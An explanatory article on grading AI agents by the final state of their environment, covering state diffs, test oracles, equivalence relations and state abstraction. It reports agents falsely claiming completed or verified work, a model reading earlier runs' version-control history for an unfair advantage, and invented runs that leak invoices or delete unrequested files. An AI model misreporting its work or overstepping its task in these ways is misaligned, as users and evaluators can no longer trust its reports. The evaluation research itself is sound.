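# Defining which final states count as the same outcome in agent tasks

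## Judging an agent by the state it leaves behind

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. It reads an instruction, calls a tool such as a command line or a calendar program, reads the result and chooses the next call, sometimes for dozens of steps, until it stops. Unlike a chatbot, which produces an answer, an agent mostly produces changes, such as a moved file, an altered booking or a new row in a database. To find out whether an agent works, developers therefore have to judge those changes, and to do so automatically, because a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) can require thousands of runs.

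Judging an agent by the state it leaves behind is difficult because correct runs rarely leave identical states. Two agents that both do the task properly may sort a table differently or leave different timestamps. Some differences between final states don't matter, some come from valid solutions that the task's author did not think of, and some are damage. To tell these apart, a grading program needs a definition of which states count as the same outcome.

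### The parts of an agent task

*STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a framework that generates test tasks for personal assistants, defines a task as five items: a prompt, an initial environment, a target final state, a scoring rubric and an executable verifier. The agent sees only the prompt and the environment, because an agent that could read the target could copy it.

A few terms roughly describe most agent benchmarks. The *instruction* is the text the agent receives. The *initial state*, s0, is everything recorded in the task's environment before the agent starts. The agent reads and changes that environment through its *tools*. A *run* is one attempt from start to stop, and its *transcript* is the full record of messages and tool calls. The *final state*, sT, is everything recorded in the environment after the agent stops. The *verifier* is the program or model that returns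 pass or fail for the run. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial", a verifier a "grader", and the final state the "outcome".

Every run has to start from the same s0, or nobody can attribute the final state to the agent. Leftovers from an earlier attempt can make a run fail through no fault of the agent, or help it succeed. In some internal tests, Anthropic observed Claude gaining an unfair advantage by reading the version-control history left by previous runs. Liang and colleagues check the starting state with a separate agent, which rebuilds each environment twice from scratch and compares the two copies before it admits the task.

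### Why graders moved from the transcript to the result

The obvious way to grade a run is to compare its tool calls with a correct reference sequence. The strict version requires an exact match. A looser version, which *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2025) describes for agents that operate graphical interfaces, requires only that the reference steps appear in the right order, with other steps allowed in between. *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of tool use, reports both an exact-match score and an inclusion score.

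*Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the comparison passes a wrong outcome and fails a correct one. The reference is a single call, `fillTank(amount=20)`. An agent that calls `fillTank(amount=20)` and then `fillTank(amount=10)` passes the looser version because it made the reference call, even though the tank has received 30 units. An agent that calls `fillTank(amount=10)` twice adds exactly 20 units but fails because it never made the reference call.

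Valid sequences differ for ordinary reasons. *TIER* (2026), which proposes a training signal that does not depend on a reference sequence, lists independent sub-goals that can be taken in any order, commuting operations (which give the same result in either order), and different functions that do the same thing. *EnvFactory* (2026) notes that parameters such as `limit`, the maximum number of records a query returns, can also vary without making the run less correct. Annotators cannot foresee every valid variation. According to *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents*, data sets typically hold a single reference path, and human reviewers often give agents higher scores than path matching does. Anthropic calls checking tool-call sequences "too rigid" because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate.

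So graders began to look at the result. In September 2024, the Gorilla project added state-based evaluation to its Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used ranking of models by their tool use. But *DynSTEER* (2026) finds that evaluators of agent transcripts still rely mostly on a single reference path.

Transcripts are also weak evidence because they contain the agent's own account of its work, which can be wrong. In Anthropic's example, an agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* opens with an agent that confirmed a hotel request but never entered it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a real and subtler case, in which an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its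 work and reported "Done". It had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, but the pull request it was supposed to update (a proposed code change awaiting review) followed a branch in a contributor's separate copy, so the pull request did not change.

Of the unfaithful claims in that study, 235 (69.3%) overstated the success of the task. Because this is a share of unfaithful claims, it does not measure how often agents in general overstate success. Two other studies start from failed runs, which is closer to what a grader needs to know. In *RUIBench* (2026), where coding agents control robots, 82.1% of Claude Code's failed episodes and 70.9% of Codex's ended with a claim that the task was complete. The test is small, with 30 tasks and one random seed. When a fresh model was given only the final camera frames that the agent had already received, it recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false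 claims and 80.9% of Codex's. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), 35 of 45 failed runs ended with a final report, and in all 35 the agent stated that it had verified every requirement.

An agent can report a false success without lying. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on repairing faulty computer systems, includes a task where an outside process breaks the database again about once per second, so no repair can last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault as resolved after a test write happened to succeed between breaks. Checks on the actual outcome failed all 11 runs, but a grader that relied on the agent's reports would have passed them.

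Inspecting the final state does not suit every task. When an agent only has to answer a question, the environment may not change, so Kim and colleagues check the response, the resulting state or both, depending on the task. *EnvFactory* argues that neither a reference transcript nor the final database is enough on its own to establish correctness, and its training reward is a weighted sum of scores for the two, minus a penalty for length. When the task is to change something, though, the final state is the most direct evidence of whether the change happened.

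### What a state contains, and how to record it

"Everything recorded in the environment" covers different things in different environments. In a file system, it includes every file's path, content, and attributes such as permissions and modification times. In a database, it includes the rows of every table and less visible items such as the counter that supplies the next record number.

The state of a desktop is messier because it is spread across many places. According to Anthropic, the scripts of OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a whole computer, inspect the file system, application settings, database contents and the properties of interface elements. Some desktop state, such as unsaved text, exists only in a program's memory, so a grader has to query the running program to see it. For an assistant that works across several applications, Liang and colleagues define the state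 as the joint state of the files, browser, terminal, calendar, email, reminders and notes.

A snapshot records that state at one moment. For a folder, a program goes through every subfolder and records each file's path with a hash of its content. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the content. With a good hash function, two files that differ by even one byte will in practice never have the same hash. For a database, the program exports each table and labels every row with its table name and primary key (the column that identifies the row).

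With one snapshot from before the run and another from after it, the program compares the two by label:

- a label only in the later snapshot is an addition;
- a label only in the earlier one is a deletion;
- a label in both with different content is a change.

The resulting list is the *state diff*. A moved file appears in it twice, as a deletion at the old path and an addition at the new one, unless the program pairs the two entries by their matching hashes.

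The state diff compares the beginning and end of one run, whereas comparing two runs means comparing their final states. If both runs began from the same s0, comparing their diffs gives the same result as comparing their final states, because s0 and the diff together determine sT. Often the second final state is the *reference state* (or golden state), the one that the task author's own solution leaves. Kim and colleagues reduce each final state to a single hash, using the standard SHA-256 function, and compare it with the hash of the reference state. This takes little computation and requires no interpretation, but it doesn't show what differs or distinguish a stray space from a deleted table.

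What a snapshot can reveal depends on how much of the state it covers and when it is taken. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, advise designers to include irrelevant parts of the state as well as relevant ones, including files that should stay unchanged. A snapshot of only the files that the task mentions can confirm the requested change but won't show damage elsewhere. As for timing, a snapshot taken during the one-second gap in *Incident-Arena*'s rigged database task would have recorded a healthy database.

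### The oracle problem

Even with a perfect snapshot, an evaluator must decide what to compare it with. Software testers have worked on this problem for decades under the name *test oracle*, a term that dates from 1978. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) defines an oracle as a procedure that distinguishes a system's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. An oracle is sometimes easy to write. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. The rule is known, so a tester can work out that 1900 is not a leap year and check the function's answer. The oracle problem is that for most real programs, the right answers are not known in advance and are hard to work out by hand. Testers therefore use partial substitutes, such as a condition that any correct output must meet, or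 a metamorphic relation, which compares two related runs.

Barr and colleagues state the difficulty precisely using an imaginary oracle G, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer but "cannot be known in all but the most trivial cases". A real oracle D is *sound* if G accepts everything D accepts, and *complete* if D accepts everything G accepts. In general, a test oracle cannot be both. A verifier for agents is an oracle in this sense. An unsound verifier passes some incorrect runs (*false acceptances*), and an incomplete one fails some correct runs (*false rejections*).

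Completeness is especially hard to achieve in agent tasks, because the verifier judges a whole environment and many different environments can satisfy one instruction. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the ground truth include every state that an agent could reach by succeeding. That is the right aim, but for many tasks nobody can list all of those states. Anthropic reports that the verifier for a flight-booking task failed its model Opus 4.5 when the model found a loophole in the airline's policy and came up with a better solution for the customer than the designers had in mind.

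### Eight runs of one task

In this invented example, an agent works in a folder with two subfolders, `inbox` and `archive`, and has a command line and an email program. The instruction is "move the March invoices from inbox to archive/2026-03 and write summary.csv with the total per supplier".

In the initial state `archive` is empty and `inbox` holds five files:

| File in `inbox` | Content |
|---|---|
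| `alder-0305.pdf` | March invoice from the supplier Alder, €120.00 |
| `alder-0319.pdf` | March invoice from Alder, €80.00 |
| `birch-0312.pdf` | March invoice from the supplier Birch, €310.50 |
| `alder-0402.pdf` | April invoice from Alder, €95.00 |
| `note.txt` | A short note |

The task author's own solution, run A, moves the three March invoices and writes a `summary.csv` with a header line, then Alder with 200.00, then Birch with 310.50. It puts the file in the top folder, beside `inbox` and `archive`, though the instruction does not say where the file should go. Real benchmarks have similar gaps. Anthropic mentions an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, which showed that an agent can fail through no fault of its own when the task asks for a script without naming a path and the tests assume one.

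The instruction also doesn't specify the order of the rows, whether to include a header, whether to write 200 or 200.00, or whether to use Windows or Unix line endings. For a table with two suppliers, each choice has two options, so sixteen different files could contain the same totals.

Seven other agents start from the same initial state and receive the same instruction. In all of their runs, `summary.csv` has the right totals and is in the same location where A put it. The counts below include only files.

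| Run | What the agent did | Files deleted | Files added | How the files differ from A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Moved the three March invoices and wrote `summary.csv` (reference) | 3 | 4 | – |
| B | As A, with Birch's row above Alder's | 3 | 4 | Content of `summary.csv` |
| C | As A, with extra spaces after the commas in `summary.csv` | 3 | 4 | Content of `summary.csv` |
| D | As A, and left a file `run.log` in the top folder | 3 | 5 | One extra file |
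| E | Copied the invoices instead of moving them | 0 | 4 | Three extra files, in `inbox` |
| F | As A, and deleted the April invoice as well | 4 | 4 | One file missing |
| G | Filed the invoices in a subfolder per supplier, such as `archive/2026-03/alder` | 3 | 4 | Paths of the three invoices |
| H | Emailed the three invoices to an outside address, then did as A | 3 | 4 | None |

Suppose all eight agents end by saying that the invoices are in the archive and the summary is ready. A verifier that reads only this message passes every run. One that counts additions and deletions passes A, B, C, G and H. One that compares the folders byte for byte passes only A and H. Which of the runs B to H reached the same outcome as A?

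## Acceptable, equivalent and similar end states

Whether runs B to H reached the same outcome as A depends on what "the same" means, and people use it to mean three different things. A final state is *acceptable* if it satisfies the task, given the initial state. Two final states are *equivalent* if they count as the same outcome. Two final states are *similar* if they are close by some measure, such as the number of files that differ or the gap between two totals.

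The three relations differ in the invoice example. Run B differs from A only in the order of two rows, which the instruction leaves open, so B is both acceptable and equivalent to A. Run F is very similar to A because only one file is missing, but that file is the April invoice, which the agent had no reason to delete. Run G is less similar to A than F is, because three files have different paths. Yet many task authors would accept G, because the invoices are still inside `archive/2026-03`. They might not call it the same outcome, since a script that looks for `archive/2026-03/alder-0305.pdf` would find nothing.

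Agents often come close without succeeding. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a test of agents on business workbooks, reports both the share of cells they get right and the share of workbooks they get entirely right. Its 100 financial modelling tasks require changes to 1,164.5 cells on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of eight models in the main comparison, got 89.69% of those cells right, but only 34.00% of its workbooks matched the reference in every cell. On debugging tasks the two figures were 50.38% and 12.00%. An agent can also fail the stricter measure by altering cells that should have stayed as they were. The share of correct cells is useful for tracking progress, but it doesn't show whether a financial model is right.

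### Two flights under $300

Suppose a user asks for any flight to Lisbon under $300, and the only two that qualify are a morning flight for $240 and an evening flight for $285. An agent that books either one has done what the user asked. But the two bookings are different outcomes, because the traveller leaves at a different hour and pays a different price.

There are also differences that don't matter. Two runs that both book the morning flight will produce different confirmation numbers and timestamps. All the states in which the agent has properly booked the morning flight form one equivalence class, and the corresponding states for the evening flight form another. The acceptable set is the union of the two:

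acceptable states = [morning flight booked] ∪ [evening flight booked]

A verifier that compares every run with one reference state accepts only one of these classes, even if it correctly ignores confirmation numbers. If the task author's solution booked the morning flight, the verifier will wrongly reject every evening booking. Ignoring more fields doesn't fix this, because the difference between the flights is real. The author has to list both options or write a condition that covers them.

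*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains a larger task of this kind. A fictional traveller needs a hotel and a train to a conference. She also needs a new return journey, because a timetable change has left her only four minutes to change trains on the way home. Three outbound journeys can be combined with a hotel within the budget of 290.00, and two return trains satisfy the travel rules. Rebooking the return is free, so the choice of return train doesn't affect the budget, and at least six sets of bookings are acceptable.

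The verifier for this task checks conditions instead of comparing the bookings with the reference solution. There must be exactly one valid outbound ticket, one valid return ticket and one hotel stay. Every connection must allow at least 12 minutes, the hotel must include breakfast and be within 1.5 km of the venue, and new spending must not exceed 290.00. Any combination that meets all the conditions passes. The cheapest outbound journey fails because it has an 8-minute connection.

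*SpreadsheetBench 2* avoids the problem by including only tasks with a single correct solution. Two experts who had not helped to build a task solved it independently, and the team revised the task until the solutions agreed, so it is fair to compare results with one reference workbook. However, a benchmark restricted in this way excludes many ordinary requests, such as "any flight under $300".

### When an equivalence relation is safe

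Let V(s0, sT) be the correct verdict, pass or fail, on a run that began in s0 and ended in sT. An equivalence relation, written ~, is *safe* for a task and an initial state if equivalent final states always get the same verdict:

if a ~ b, then V(s0, a) = V(s0, b)

In a safe relation, the states in each class are either all acceptable or all unacceptable, so a verifier can judge one member and apply the verdict to the rest. An unsafe relation has at least one class that contains both acceptable and unacceptable states, so any single verdict on that class will be wrong for some of its members.

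For example, having the same numbers of added and deleted files is an equivalence relation, but an unsafe one. It puts H in the same class as A, despite the emailed invoices. If an agent archived the April invoice and left a March one in the inbox, its end state would also be in that class, because the agent would still have deleted three files and added four.

Whether a relation is safe depends on the task. Ignoring row order is safe for the invoice summary under the current instruction. If the instruction asked for suppliers in alphabetical order, A would pass and B would fail, so ignoring row order would be unsafe.

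One relation is *finer* than another if it splits the other's classes into smaller ones, and *coarser* if it merges them. Exact identity, under which each state is equivalent only to itself, is the finest relation. It is safe for every task because a class with one member can't contain states with different verdicts. The coarsest safe relation treats two states as equivalent whenever they get the same verdict, since merging any further would put passing and failing states in the same class. Every safe relation lies between these two, and splitting the classes of a safe relation always gives another safe relation.

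| Relation | Classes among the eight runs |
|---|---|
| Exact identity | {A}, {B}, {C}, {D}, {E}, {F}, {G}, {H} |
| Identity except for row order and extra spaces in `summary.csv` | {A, B, C}, {D}, {E}, {F}, {G}, {H} |
| Same verdict | {A, B, C, D, G}, {E, F, H} |

These groupings assume that the snapshot covers the email program, where H's messages appear, and that the task author tolerates D's log file and G's extra subfolders. They also leave out timestamps.

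If only identical final states count as the same outcome, a verifier can't generalise. Each of the sixteen ways of writing `summary.csv` is its own class, so a comparison with the reference rejects fifteen correct files. If timestamps count too, even a repeat of run A would fail.

The same-verdict relation ignores differences in what happened. E left unwanted copies, F destroyed a document and H leaked three invoices, but the relation counts all three as the same outcome because they all failed. It also counts the morning and evening flights as one outcome because both passed. As a method of grading, the relation is circular, because nobody can tell which states are equivalent before knowing their verdicts.

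Comparing runs by their verdicts alone can still be the right way to measure reliability. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) does this, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines outcome consistency as whether an agent consistently succeeds or fails when it repeats a task. By that measure, an agent that books the morning flight on Monday and the evening flight on Tuesday is consistent, which is reasonable if the user has no preference. But an agent that fails by leaving extra copies in one run and by deleting a document in the next is equally consistent, and its owner would probably want to know the difference.

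Most comparisons need a relation of intermediate strictness, such as one that ignores confirmation numbers but distinguishes flights. The theory of state abstraction covers how much a description of a state can leave out.

### Why closeness does not produce classes

If a is equivalent to b and b is equivalent to c, then a must be equivalent to c. Closeness does not have this property. With a tolerance of 0.01, 10.000 matches 10.008 and 10.008 matches 10.016, but 10.000 does not match 10.016 because they differ by 0.016.

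The problem is much older than computing. In *Science and Hypothesis*, Poincaré described experiments in which people could not distinguish a weight of 10 grammes from one of 11, or 11 from 12, but could easily distinguish 10 from 12. Programmers meet the same problem when they compare decimal numbers. Guava, a Java library from Google, includes a function in *DoubleMath* that tests whether two numbers are within a tolerance of each other. According to its documentation, the test is not an equivalence relation and is unsuitable for Java's standard equality method.

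The number of distinct outcomes an evaluator counts can therefore depend on the order in which a program reads the runs. Suppose three agents report totals of 10.000, 10.008 and 10.016, and a program adds each total to a group if it is within 0.01 of the group's first member. The program produces two groups if it starts with 10.000, but only one if it starts with 10.008. Requiring two totals to match whenever both match a third would be worse, since 1,250 steps of 0.008 lead from 10 to 20, and every number in between would count as the same.

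Rounding fixes this problem. If a program rounds every number to two decimals before comparing them, two numbers are equivalent exactly when they round to the same value. If A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is also equivalent to C. The three totals become 10.00, 10.01 and 10.02, which are three separate outcomes. But rounding creates boundaries that can separate close numbers and merge more distant ones. For example, 10.004 and 10.006 round to 10.00 and 10.01, while 10.006 and 10.014 both round to 10.01 although they are four times as far apart. Rounding to more decimals moves the boundaries but doesn't remove them.

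According to *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026), the original SpreadsheetBench evaluator rounds numbers to two decimals, cuts times to the minute and treats an empty cell as equal to an absent one before it compares a workbook with the reference. If the reference held 10.004, an answer of 10.006 would fail because the two values round to 10.00 and 10.01.

A tolerance works well when every answer is compared with the same fixed value. *SpatialBench* (2025), which tests agents on the analysis of biological data, gives an example in which the correct number of cells after filtering is 1,374,915 and any answer within 50 of it passes. The margin allows for reasonable choices, such as the order in which an agent applies the filters. Answers of 1,374,870 and 1,374,960 both pass although they are 90 apart, because the rule defines which answers are acceptable, not which are equivalent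 to each other. If a team replaces the reference value with the output of a run that passed, the accepted range can drift by up to 50 with each replacement.

A tolerance around a fixed value therefore suits verdicts, and rounding suits grouping runs. When a database stores money in whole cents, comparing the amounts exactly is usually simpler than either method.

### Why the verdict needs the initial state

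If every run of a task starts from the same initial state, the author can define success as a fixed set of final states. This does not work when the initial state changes. Suppose the inbox in the invoice example had also held a March invoice from a third supplier, Cedar. A final state identical to A's, which served as the reference, would now have to fail because the Cedar invoice would have disappeared and the summary would be incomplete.

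Many instructions, such as "move these files", "raise every price by 5%" or "keep the current status", only make sense relative to a starting state. The usual unstated requirement to leave everything else alone also depends on that state. The acceptance relation therefore has to be a set of pairs (s0, sT) of starting and final states, and Gupta defines a verifier as a function of both.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), a proposal for checking agents' work in live systems, describes the same dependence in terms of changes. Before the agent acts, an approving party uses the task requirements, the current state and the business rules to set the list of lasting changes it will accept. The agent may not derive that list from its own tool calls, because it would then be certifying its own work.

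A verifier with a hard-coded answer can look correct as long as it runs from the initial state its author had in mind. The mistake shows up only when someone changes that state and runs the verifier again.

### Testing verifiers from a changed start

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) did this systematically in *AgentProofBench*, a benchmark of 97 tasks from 79 families on four web services: the issue tracker Linear, the messaging service Slack, the file store Box and a calendar. They tested verifier programs that two DeepSeek models, Flash and Pro, wrote for individual tasks. Each program could read the state before and after a run and returned pass, fail or unknown. The prompt told the models to derive any requirement that depends on the initial state from the state before the run, so verifiers written without that instruction may perform worse than these did.

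The study of reuse took one task from each of 48 families and kept its instruction fixed across three initial states. The *source* state was the one for which a model had written the program. The *background* state differed from it only in data unrelated to the task. The *related* state differed in something the task depended on, such as the person a name referred to or a value the agent had to preserve. For the 144 initial states, the researchers prepared 558 final states, 270 correct and 288 incorrect. For 42 of the 48 tasks, the correct final states included two legitimately different outcomes.

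They also added a replay test, which takes a decision that was right from the source state and repeats it from the related state, where it is wrong. A verifier that has stored the old answer will tend to accept the repeated decision.

In the task `linear_52`, an agent manages the plots of a community garden. Among other things, it has to assign Plot B3 to Rashida and keep the plot's initial status. That status was Active in the source state and Dormant in the related state. One program by Pro had "Active" written into its code. From the related state, it rejected runs that correctly left the plot Dormant and accepted a run that wrongly changed it to Active. Pro's second program for the task compared the final status with the initial one and got every case right from both states. The two checks give the same result from the source state because the initial status there is Active.

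Other programs made the same kind of mistake with people and files. In `linear_44`, both of Flash's programs stored the internal identifier of a user called Elena, and they rejected all correct work once the name belonged to another user. In `box_141`, a program by Pro judged all twelve ordinary test cases correctly but accepted a replay that left out a newly required file. The program had looked for the relevant data in the wrong part of the file and found only eight of the nine files that qualified.

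Ning and colleagues compared the reused programs with programs that the same models wrote from scratch for the related state. The table below reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct states that a program accepts and the share of incorrect states that it rejects.

| Result on the related state | Flash, reused | Flash, rewritten | Pro, reused | Pro, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
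| Balanced accuracy | 93.23% | 94.79% | 90.36% | 95.31% |
| Programs with every verdict right, including the replay test | 82 of 96 | 82 of 96 | 79 of 96 | 86 of 96 |
| Replays wrongly accepted | 6 of 96 | 5 of 96 | 5 of 96 | 2 of 96 |

Most reused programs followed the changed requirement. Reuse lowered balanced accuracy by 1.56 percentage points for Flash and 4.95 for Pro, but both 95% intervals include zero, so the study doesn't establish that reuse is worse on average. Changes to unrelated data altered no verdicts. Only a minority of the reused programs had stored answers like "Active", but tests using only the source state would have missed this error.

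A second study measured what happens when an agent has to act on the verdicts. In 22 task families, a verifier by Pro controlled whether an agent's work was released. If the verifier did not return a pass, the agent was told that the check had not accepted the outcome and could continue, up to twice. Each of the 44 pairings of a verifier with an agent's run was tested from two starting points, where the agent had originally finished and partway through the run. Each verifier's results on its *panel*, the set of final states with known verdicts for the same initial state, give context for the deliveries.

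The verifier made no errors on the panel in 33 pairings, and the system delivered correct work from both starting points in 32 of them. The verifier made at least one error in the other 11 pairings, and the system delivered correct work both times in only one of them. All 17 cases in which the verifier withheld the work came from these 11 pairings, and the work was correct in 13 of those cases.

Some wrong verdicts caused the agent to replace a correct final state with an incorrect one. In `linear45`, the agent had correctly assigned issues to the current Backend team, but the verifier rejected the result. The agent then moved two issues to the old team, and the verifier accepted that. From the partway starting points, with a plain instruction to keep checking and finish the task, Flash delivered the correct result in 20 of 22 cases and Pro in 22 of 22. Under the verifier's control, Flash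 did so in 17 cases and Pro in 16.

The contrast between 32 of 33 and 1 of 11 is large, but Ning and colleagues classify this analysis as exploratory, and the 44 pairings come from only 22 families. Part of the link is also to be expected, because the panel and the live run share an initial state. Of the 36 pairings whose verifiers had passed every test from the source state, three had verifiers that made errors on the related panel, and all three ended in incorrect or withheld work. Anyone who reuses a verifier should therefore first test it on labelled examples from the new initial state.

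Ning and colleagues also traced 149 false rejections by 22 programs to their causes. Only eight came from leaving out a legitimate alternative. Another 16 came from other mistakes in linking the task to the right objects, nine from requirements to preserve something the instruction had not mentioned, and seven from overly exact matching. The remaining 109, or 73%, involved how a program handled identifiers or data representation.

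## When a difference between two states can be ignored

An identifier, a row order or a timestamp matters only if a person or program later depends on it. This suggests that an evaluator can ignore any difference between two final states that no relevant observer could later detect. An *observer* is any person or program that uses the environment after the agent stops.

More exactly, two final states a and b are equivalent for a set of observers O if

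o(w(a)) = o(w(b)) for every observer o in O and every sequence w of later operations

Here w(a) is the state reached by carrying out the sequence of operations w from state a, and o(w(a)) is what the observer then finds. The sequence can be empty, so the rule also covers an observer who looks before any operation is carried out. Because the rule requires results to be equal, not just close, it always gives an equivalence relation.

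Adding an observer to O can split equivalence classes but never merge them. If O includes a program that hashes every byte, only identical states are equivalent. If O contains only a perfect verifier, and nothing happens after the run, two states are equivalent whenever they receive the same verdict. The choice of observers determines where a relation falls between these two.

### Several lists, one set

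Programmers met this problem when they tried to prove programs correct. A mathematical set has no order, but a program that stores a set as a list has to put its elements in some order. The lists [3, 7] and [7, 3] both represent the set {3, 7}. Hoare (1972), in *Proof of correctness of data representations*, simplified such proofs with what programmers now call an *abstraction function*, which maps each stored state to the abstract object it represents:

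α([3, 7]) = α([7, 3]) = {3, 7}

The operations have to respect this function. Inserting x into the list must have the same effect, after abstraction, as adding x to the set:

α(insert(x, list)) = α(list) ∪ {x}

The University of Washington's *Correctness of data structures*, a lecture slide on Hoare's method, states the same requirement for pushing an item onto a stack. If every operation meets it, code that uses only those operations gets the same answers from either list. Even a lookup can then change the stored data harmlessly. For example, it might move the item it finds to the front of the list, which makes the next search faster without changing the set.

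In the invoice example, `summary.csv` represents the set {(Alder, 200.00), (Birch, 310.50)} in both run A and run B. Looking up Birch's total gives the same answer from either file, but reading the first row returns Alder in A and Birch in B. A program that reads the first row depends on row order, which is not part of the set.

AdaCore, which makes tools for the programming language Ada, describes its set library with two models. One contains only the elements, and the other is a sequence that records the order in which a program goes through them. A proof about membership needs only the first model, while a proof about a loop may need the second.

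### Passing the same tests

Robin Milner's *observational equivalence* is a version of the rule for concurrent processes, which are programs that run side by side and exchange messages. Inputs and outputs alone don't describe such a program, because its behaviour also depends on when and how other programs interact with it. Two processes are equivalent if each can keep matching the other's visible actions, whatever internal steps they take in between.

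*Testing Equivalences for Processes* (De Nicola and Hennessy, 1984) treats two processes as equivalent, with respect to a chosen set of tests, if they pass exactly the same tests in that set. The choice of tests depends on the setting. For example, if a programming language has real-time features, the tests should be able to take time into account.

Because the same test can succeed on one run and fail on the next, De Nicola and Hennessy say that a process *may* satisfy a test if at least one possible run succeeds, and *must* satisfy it if every possible run does. *Incident-Arena*'s rigged database *may* satisfy a test write, whereas a properly repaired one *must* satisfy it.

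### Surviving the next command

Two states can look the same but behave differently after a later change. Suppose a folder contains `report.csv` and `backup.csv`, with the same text in both. In one state they are separate files, and in the other they are hard links, meaning two names for a single stored file. Any program that reads the text gets the same result from both states. If the user then appends a line to `report.csv`, the backup keeps the old text in the first state but changes too in the second, leaving the user without a copy of the original version.

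An equivalence relation therefore has to survive later operations:

if a ~ b, then op(a) ~ op(b) for every operation op that could follow

The definition at the start of this section meets this condition because it covers every sequence of operations, but a relation based on a single observation of the final state may not meet it.

De Nicola and Hennessy showed that two processes can pass all the same tests and still behave differently as parts of something larger. Their abstract example can be restated with two vending machines. One offers coffee, and the other takes an unobservable internal step and then offers coffee. No test distinguishes them. If an engineer adds tea to each machine as an alternative to everything it did before, the first machine always serves a customer who chooses tea. The second can take its internal step before the customer chooses, which commits it to coffee and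 leaves the customer unable to get tea. De Nicola and Hennessy therefore also required related processes to stay related inside every larger program.

Agents can create the same problem with a settings file. One agent writes the default timeout of 30 seconds into the file, and another leaves the line out. The application behaves the same with either file until an administrator changes the default to 60 seconds. After that, the timeout is still 30 seconds with the first file but 60 with the second.

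*STATE2STATE* (Lei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to reach states that a random explorer has already found, and it counts a state as reached when a single text observation matches the target text. The paper limits the method to environments where matching observations reliably indicate equivalent states. Used before ordinary training, the method raised the average success of the model Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, from 92.36% to 97.45%. Matching is therefore good enough for training, but it would be weaker as a definition of the same outcome, because two states can share a description of one room and differ in the next room.

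### What a decision-maker can leave out

A *Markov decision process* is a mathematical model of repeated choice. In each state s, the decision-maker takes an action a, receives a reward R(s, a) and has some probability of moving to each possible next state. Real problems have too many states to consider one by one, so researchers merge some of them with a state abstraction φ. In 2006 Li, Walsh and Littman sorted these abstractions into five types according to what they preserve.

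The strictest is *model-irrelevance*, for which *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) gives bisimulation as another name. It allows φ to merge s1 and s2 only if, for every action a and every merged state x,

R(s1, a) = R(s2, a)

Pr(next state is in x | s1, a) = Pr(next state is in x | s2, a)

We can ignore the difference between two states only if they give the same immediate reward and lead to the same classes of states with the same probabilities. The next states then meet the same conditions, so the match holds through any series of actions.

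A looser type is *Q\*-irrelevance*. Q\*(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, with later rewards usually counting for less. This type allows φ to merge two states only if

Q\*(s1, a) = Q\*(s2, a) for every action a

Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise which of the five types are safe for planning:

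| Type | Merged states must share | Does the best plan for the merged states stay optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Rewards and transition probabilities | Yes |
| Q^π | The value of every action under every policy | Yes |
| Q\* | The value of every action, with optimal choices afterwards | Yes |
| a\* | The best action and its value | Yes |
| π\* | The best action | Not always |

A small grid world illustrates how the Q\*, a\* and π\* abstractions differ. Each state consists of the decision-maker's position (X and Y), a colour and a counter. Raising the counter always carries a penalty of 1, while the penalty for changing the colour depends on the colour. Neither the colour nor the counter affects the best route. The Q\* abstraction drops the counter but has to keep the colour because the penalty for changing it varies. The a\* abstraction drops both, since an optimal decision-maker never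 changes the colour. The π\* abstraction keeps only X, and planning with it gives a worse route.

The colour therefore matters to anyone who might press the wrong button, though not to someone who will always act optimally. People who take over a file system from an agent might make mistakes, so model-irrelevance is the better standard for final states. But it takes the rewards as given, whereas an evaluator has to decide what counts. Applying it also requires the true model of the environment, as Jong and Stone point out, and nobody has one for a desktop full of applications.

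Whether a difference can be ignored also depends on the purpose. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) introduces separate conditions for using data that one policy collected to estimate how well another would perform.

### The argument and its premises

The case for ignoring a difference between two final states rests on three premises:

1. A final state matters only through what observers could later find in it or do with it.
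2. The evaluator has identified every observer who counts, and how far into the future they count.
3. None of these observers could tell the two states apart, whatever operations follow.

If all three are true, the two states are the same outcome.

The first premise is false for some tasks. If an agent reads a confidential file and changes nothing, the final state is right, but the user may still object to the agent reading the file. The word "could" also matters, because if the premise were about what observers *would* do, an agent could safely delete any document its owner had forgotten. In run F, for example, the agent deleted the April invoice, which perhaps nobody would have opened for a year.

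The second premise is the hardest to satisfy. The user is an obvious observer, but other programs often depend on details that no user would notice. Run C put extra spaces after the commas in `summary.csv`. If the header line is `supplier, total`, Python's standard CSV reader treats the space as part of the second column's name, so a script that looks for a column called `total` stops with an error. Ignoring the spaces is still safe if only people read the file.

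An auditor may check who changed a record and when, even if its content is correct. An evaluator who doesn't consider what the auditor checks could treat an approved payment and an unapproved one as the same outcome because the amounts match.

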